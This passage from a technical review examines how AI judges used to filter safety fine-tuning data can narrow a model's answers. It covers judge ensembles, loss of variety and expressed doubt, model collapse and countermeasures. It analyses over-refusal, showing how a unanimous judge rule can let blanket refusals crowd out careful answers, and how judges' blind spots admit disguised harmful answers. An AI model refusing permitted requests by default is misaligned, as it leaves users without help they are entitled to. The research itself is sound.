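#### Using several judges

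One improvement is to combine judges with different weaknesses, as Gupta and colleagues did by having three safety classifiers vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that using groups of judges also reduced, but didn't remove, the effect of apologetic wording on judgments.

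In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, using four judges with independent blind spots, and letting any one of them reject an answer, cut the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth cut it only to 22%, because most of the checks went to answers that the judge could already assess correctly. Real judges share training data and probably many blind spots, so using four should help less than it did in the simulation.

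Requiring every judge to agree also has a drawback that the simulation didn't include. If four independent judges each accept refusals 99% of the time and careful answers 80% of the time, all four will accept 96% of the refusals but only 41% of the careful answers. Refusals would then outnumber careful answers after three rounds, compared with nine for a single judge. So a rule that catches more of the harm a single judge would miss can also speed up over-refusal, unless at least one judge rejects needlessly unhelpful refusals.

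Developers can instead keep one judge out of training and use it only to measure the result, unlike Lee and colleagues, who used Llama Guard for both. A held-out judge exposes only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the training judge, but there may be many of those. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, all eight judges, one of them a crude keyword matcher, agreed on only 55.5% of the unaltered answers. Human reviewers can also read the answers on which the judges disagree, which should be more productive than reading a random sample. The held-out judge loses its value if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose between models, because they are then selecting for its mistakes as well.

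## Loss of variety and of expressed uncertainty

Filtering is meant to remove only the answers that the judge rejects. Real training can also lose answers that the judge accepts.

One cause is chance. Suppose the judge accepts everything the model writes for some prompt, and one careful answer has a probability of 2%. The chance that 32 samples all miss it is $0.98^{32}$, or 52%. If fine-tuning copies the sampled proportions exactly, the answer's probability then falls to zero and later rounds cannot recover it. In the other 48% of cases its probability rises to 4.2% on average, so the overall average stays at 2%. After a second round of 32 samples, the chance that the model has lost the answer rises to 66%. A real network seldom cuts an answer's probability to exactly zero. If the probability fell to 0.5%, the next 32 samples would include the answer 15% of the time.

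Repeated epochs over one or two accepted answers also favour those exact texts over other acceptable ones.

Best-of-$N$ selection can also eliminate a style that the judge scores almost as highly as another. Suppose a model refuses curtly 20% of the time and with an explanation 80% of the time, and the judge scores curt refusals very slightly higher. The best of five samples is then curt 67% of the time. If the model is trained to fit the selected samples perfectly, a second round raises that to 99.6%. The accept-all rule would have left the split at 20 to 80.

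### Measuring variety

The standard measure of variety is entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. The four answers in the fake bank message example have an entropy of 1.28 nats before filtering and 0.67 nats after perfect filtering. Entropy nearly halves even though the filter removes no acceptable answers. A fairer test measures entropy among the acceptable answers only, which is 0.67 nats both before and after filtering.

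For long texts, researchers usually average the entropy of each next-token choice, or count distinct final answers or distinct short word sequences. Many also use pass@k at large $k$, but Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out a gap in it. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

which depends on $p$ but not on how many different solutions make up $p$. A model that uses ten methods and a model that recites one will score the same if both succeed half the time. Pass@k at large $k$ can still reveal problems that a model has almost stopped solving, which is what the dispute over new abilities concerns.

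### Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO

Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems that the model sometimes solved. For the filtered version, they sampled eight answers per problem and trained on the shortest correct one. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the row on word sequences, which covers two.

| | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
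| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Share of three-word sequences that are distinct, correct solutions only | 0.512 | 0.436 |
| Accuracy on one attempt | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| Solved at least once in 32 attempts | 97.2% | 96.9% |

GRPO reduced variety and filtered fine-tuning slightly increased it, while pass@32 barely differed. Each GSM8K problem has one right answer, so additional distinct answers are mostly wrong, and filtered training lowered single-attempt accuracy by one or two points. The word-sequence measure avoids this problem, but it compares only the two trained models, so it doesn't show whether either gained variety over the starting model. On hard competition problems, filtered training also lowered pass@k by about three points at up to four attempts, whereas GRPO made no statistically clear difference.

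*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code for graphics chips, reports the opposite effect. In early trials that kept only the best verified program for each prompt, the model's entropy fell to about a tenth of its previous level after fine-tuning, and the model began to imitate a few common templates. RAFT++ also lost variety as training went on. Filtered fine-tuning therefore has no fixed effect on entropy. The number of distinct answers per prompt and the number of passes over them probably matter, but these studies also differ in model and task.

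### How extra information removes doubt

A model can also come to express doubt less often, even when every training answer is correct. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of adding extra information to the prompt of the model copy that supplies the training signal.

They measured how much the extra text $c$ reveals about an ideal answer $y^*$ to a question $x$ as

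$$I(y^*; c \mid x) = H(y^* \mid x) - H(y^* \mid x, c),$$

where $H$ is entropy. This is the amount by which the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. They call it the richness of the context. They then gave R1-Distill 7B 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed, with different amounts of help, and counted ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps".

| Extra text in the prompt | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer |
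|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A correct solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The rate of doubt words fell from 14 to under 5 per thousand tokens, so shorter answers alone don't explain why there were fewer of them. A model that has already seen the solution has little uncertainty to express about its steps.

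#### Training on the confident answers

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. One set came from prompts without help and the other from prompts that included the full solution. They removed the solution from the prompts before training.

| R1-Distill 7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
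| After training on unaided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| After training on answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Plain rejection-sampled self-distillation (middle row) did little harm, but the method in the bottom row, which resembles STaR's use of hints, did a great deal, even though an answer checker would accept every example in both sets. Kim and colleagues conclude that the aided answers taught the model a confident style that relies on information it won't have when it works alone.

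Their other experiments used SDPO, which has no filter. Like OPSA, it scores every token with a copy of the model that sees extra text. When that text was the full solution, R1-Distill 7B's performance fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller. GRPO raised accuracy slightly on both tests and made doubt words a little more common.

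These comparisons don't show whether the loss of doubt caused the damage or only accompanied it. To check, the researchers ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten doubt words. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm. The rest could come from losing expressions of doubt that aren't on the list or other parts of the reasoning.

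The effect also reinforced itself when the copy slowly followed the model in training instead of staying fixed, so answers shortened further and accuracy fell more. Repeated rounds of steered sampling could create a similar feedback loop, since each round's samples would come from a more confident model, but the study did not test this.

#### Why the same training helps on some tasks

Earlier work found that SDPO made models more concise and more accurate in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to task coverage, the range of problems in training. The chemistry data had only six main types of question, and the programming study used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 varied mathematics problems and tested on new ones.

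They tested this by training Qwen3 8B on between 1 and 512 of the mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, shortening the answers further began to lower the training score. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, whose problems were unseen, SDPO hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. A narrow training set can therefore hide the damage, because a model doesn't need to express uncertainty on problems it has practised.

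### Confidence after repeated rounds

Doubt also matters when a model reports how likely it is to be right. When a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence, for example, it is right 70% of the time. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on the MATH dataset and asked each model whether its own answers were correct. They measured its confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

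| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, STaR | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, STaR | Calibration error, EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3 3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
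| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

STaR's effect on calibration varied by model and dataset in Yeom and colleagues' results, although they describe worse calibration as a consistent drawback. Calibration error tripled in Qwen3 4B and hardly changed in the Llama models. But on GSM8K, which none of the models had trained on, Qwen3 4B's error fell from 0.364 to 0.099.

Their own method, EPICAR, uses the answers that STaR discards. It trains the model to write the correct answers, as STaR does, and also to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given answer is correct. The wrong answers supply the "no" examples, but the model isn't trained to write them. Compared with before training, EPICAR lowered calibration error in three of the six models and raised it in the other three. It also gave higher accuracy than STaR in every model except the smallest, where accuracy was slightly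 lower.

### Model collapse with and without a judge

The permanent loss of rare answers is a small case of model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) trained each generation of a small language model on text generated by the previous one. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

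The generated text in that experiment was unfiltered, so the results don't directly predict what happens when a judge filters it. In the theory behind the experiment, if there is a finite set of possible answers and a fixed number of samples per generation, a model that copies its sample exactly will eventually give only one answer, by chance. The probability that a particular answer survives equals its initial share, which is 2% for the careful answer above.

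A judge adds information that unfiltered training lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degenerated without a judge but became clearer than at the start when a judge filtered the output. In a simpler statistical model, the researchers prove that filtered retraining converges on the judge's own estimate, and that a stricter judge changes only how fast this happens. Early gains therefore stall or reverse if the judge is biased.

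*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) reaches a result similar to Brun and Sun's for repeated selection by a score, but also covers ties. Outputs that share the top score keep their original proportions, so selection by a consistent yes/no judge preserves every accepted answer, while selection by a finely graded score can leave only one answer.

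#### How much original data is enough

If a fraction $m$ of the training data in every round comes from the starting model's original distribution, and the fit is perfect, no answer's probability can fall below $m$ times its original value. At $m = 0.1$, the answer that started at 2% keeps at least 0.2%. The KL divergence of the original distribution from the trained one also cannot exceed $\log(1/m)$, which is 2.3 nats at $m = 0.1$.

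Adding each round's data to a growing pool gives weaker protection. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that such a pool prevents collapse when nobody selects the samples. But Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that variety still shrinks to zero if each round keeps only the samples closest to a fixed ideal. If each round adds as much data as the original set contained, the original data make up a tenth of the pool after nine rounds and a hundredth after 99, so the minimum variety they guarantee keeps falling.

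Qiao and colleagues' proof uses bell-shaped distributions, and language models may lose variety at a different rate. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that on mathematics problems filtered by a reward model, language models trained with a fixed number of samples per round improved and then declined. Increasing the number each round gave steadier progress, though some of those runs also declined after very long training. The steadier progress is some evidence that chance losses are part of the problem in language models too, since larger samples miss fewer rare answers.

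### What narrowing could mean for safety

None of these experiments measured variety among refusals or expressed uncertainty in safety decisions, so applying their results to safety is partly conjecture. Less variety can even improve safety. If an attacker sends the same request 64 times, a model that always gives the same appropriate refusal is safer than one that gives varied answers, a few of them harmful.

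Uniform refusals are a problem when they replace useful answers. This can happen because a slightly biased judge makes blanket refusals more common each round, or because rare careful answers disappear by chance. Losing careful answers also limits later training. Suppose developers realise after several rounds that their judge was accepting curt refusals too readily, and they replace it with a better one. If careful answers have fallen from 5% of samples to 0.1%, the developers will have to draw 1,000 samples on average to find one, instead of 20.

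A drop in expressed doubt could matter most for ambiguous requests, where a model should weigh an innocent reading against a harmful one. ThinkSafe uses an instruction stating that the request is harmful, much as Kim and colleagues' prompts revealed the solution. A model trained on the resulting refusals might learn to assume harm without checking. Lee and colleagues had added no instruction to harmless requests, so their reasoning tests provide little evidence about this risk. A more informative test would count expressions of doubt in the model's reasoning about borderline requests before and after training.

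### Countermeasures

Drawing more samples is the simplest way to avoid losing rare answers by chance. An answer with a 2% probability has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 150 samples. Keeping several answers per prompt also reduces repetition. MusaCoder grouped correct programs by structure, kept four to eight from different groups, and picked one at random for each epoch. It reports that this slowed the fall in entropy.

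Removing near-duplicates can increase the share of harmful answers that the judge accepted by mistake. Suppose 32 accepted answers consist of 30 almost identical refusals, one careful answer and one disguised harmful answer. Keeping one from each group raises the share of both the careful answer and the harmful one from 3% to 33%. Developers who select for variety should therefore check the unusual answers by hand or with a stronger judge. The same caution applies to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which fine-tunes a model on a deliberately varied set of its own answers without a judge. The paper reports wider coverage of problems, but for dangerous requests the varied answers would include some that comply.

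The measure used to filter for variety also matters. *No Model Required* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning in which a filter removed texts with many long repeated passages. The resulting models produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than models trained without a filter. Filtering by the model's own token probabilities gave no clear benefit, because nearly all texts received similar scores after one round of fine-tuning.

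Developers can also add a KL penalty, which penalises divergence from the starting model. This penalty preserves rare but valid reasoning in Bu and colleagues' toy model, but it changed almost nothing when Rath and colleagues added it to filtered fine-tuning, perhaps because entropy was already rising. *PriFT* (2026) instead weights the fine-tuning loss by the starting model's probabilities. It kept more variety than a method that used the current model's probabilities, and its pass@k continued to improve up to 64 attempts.

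On dangerous requests, however, a KL penalty or a share of unfiltered original data preserves bad answers as well as good ones. If the starting model complies half the time, a 10% share of its unfiltered answers keeps compliance at 5% or more. Developers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless requests, as Lee and colleagues did, and by reusing only accepted answers from earlier rounds for dangerous requests. Neither step restores expressions of doubt that a steering instruction has removed. Restoring them requires samples that include reasoning from a model that was not given the verdict in advance.
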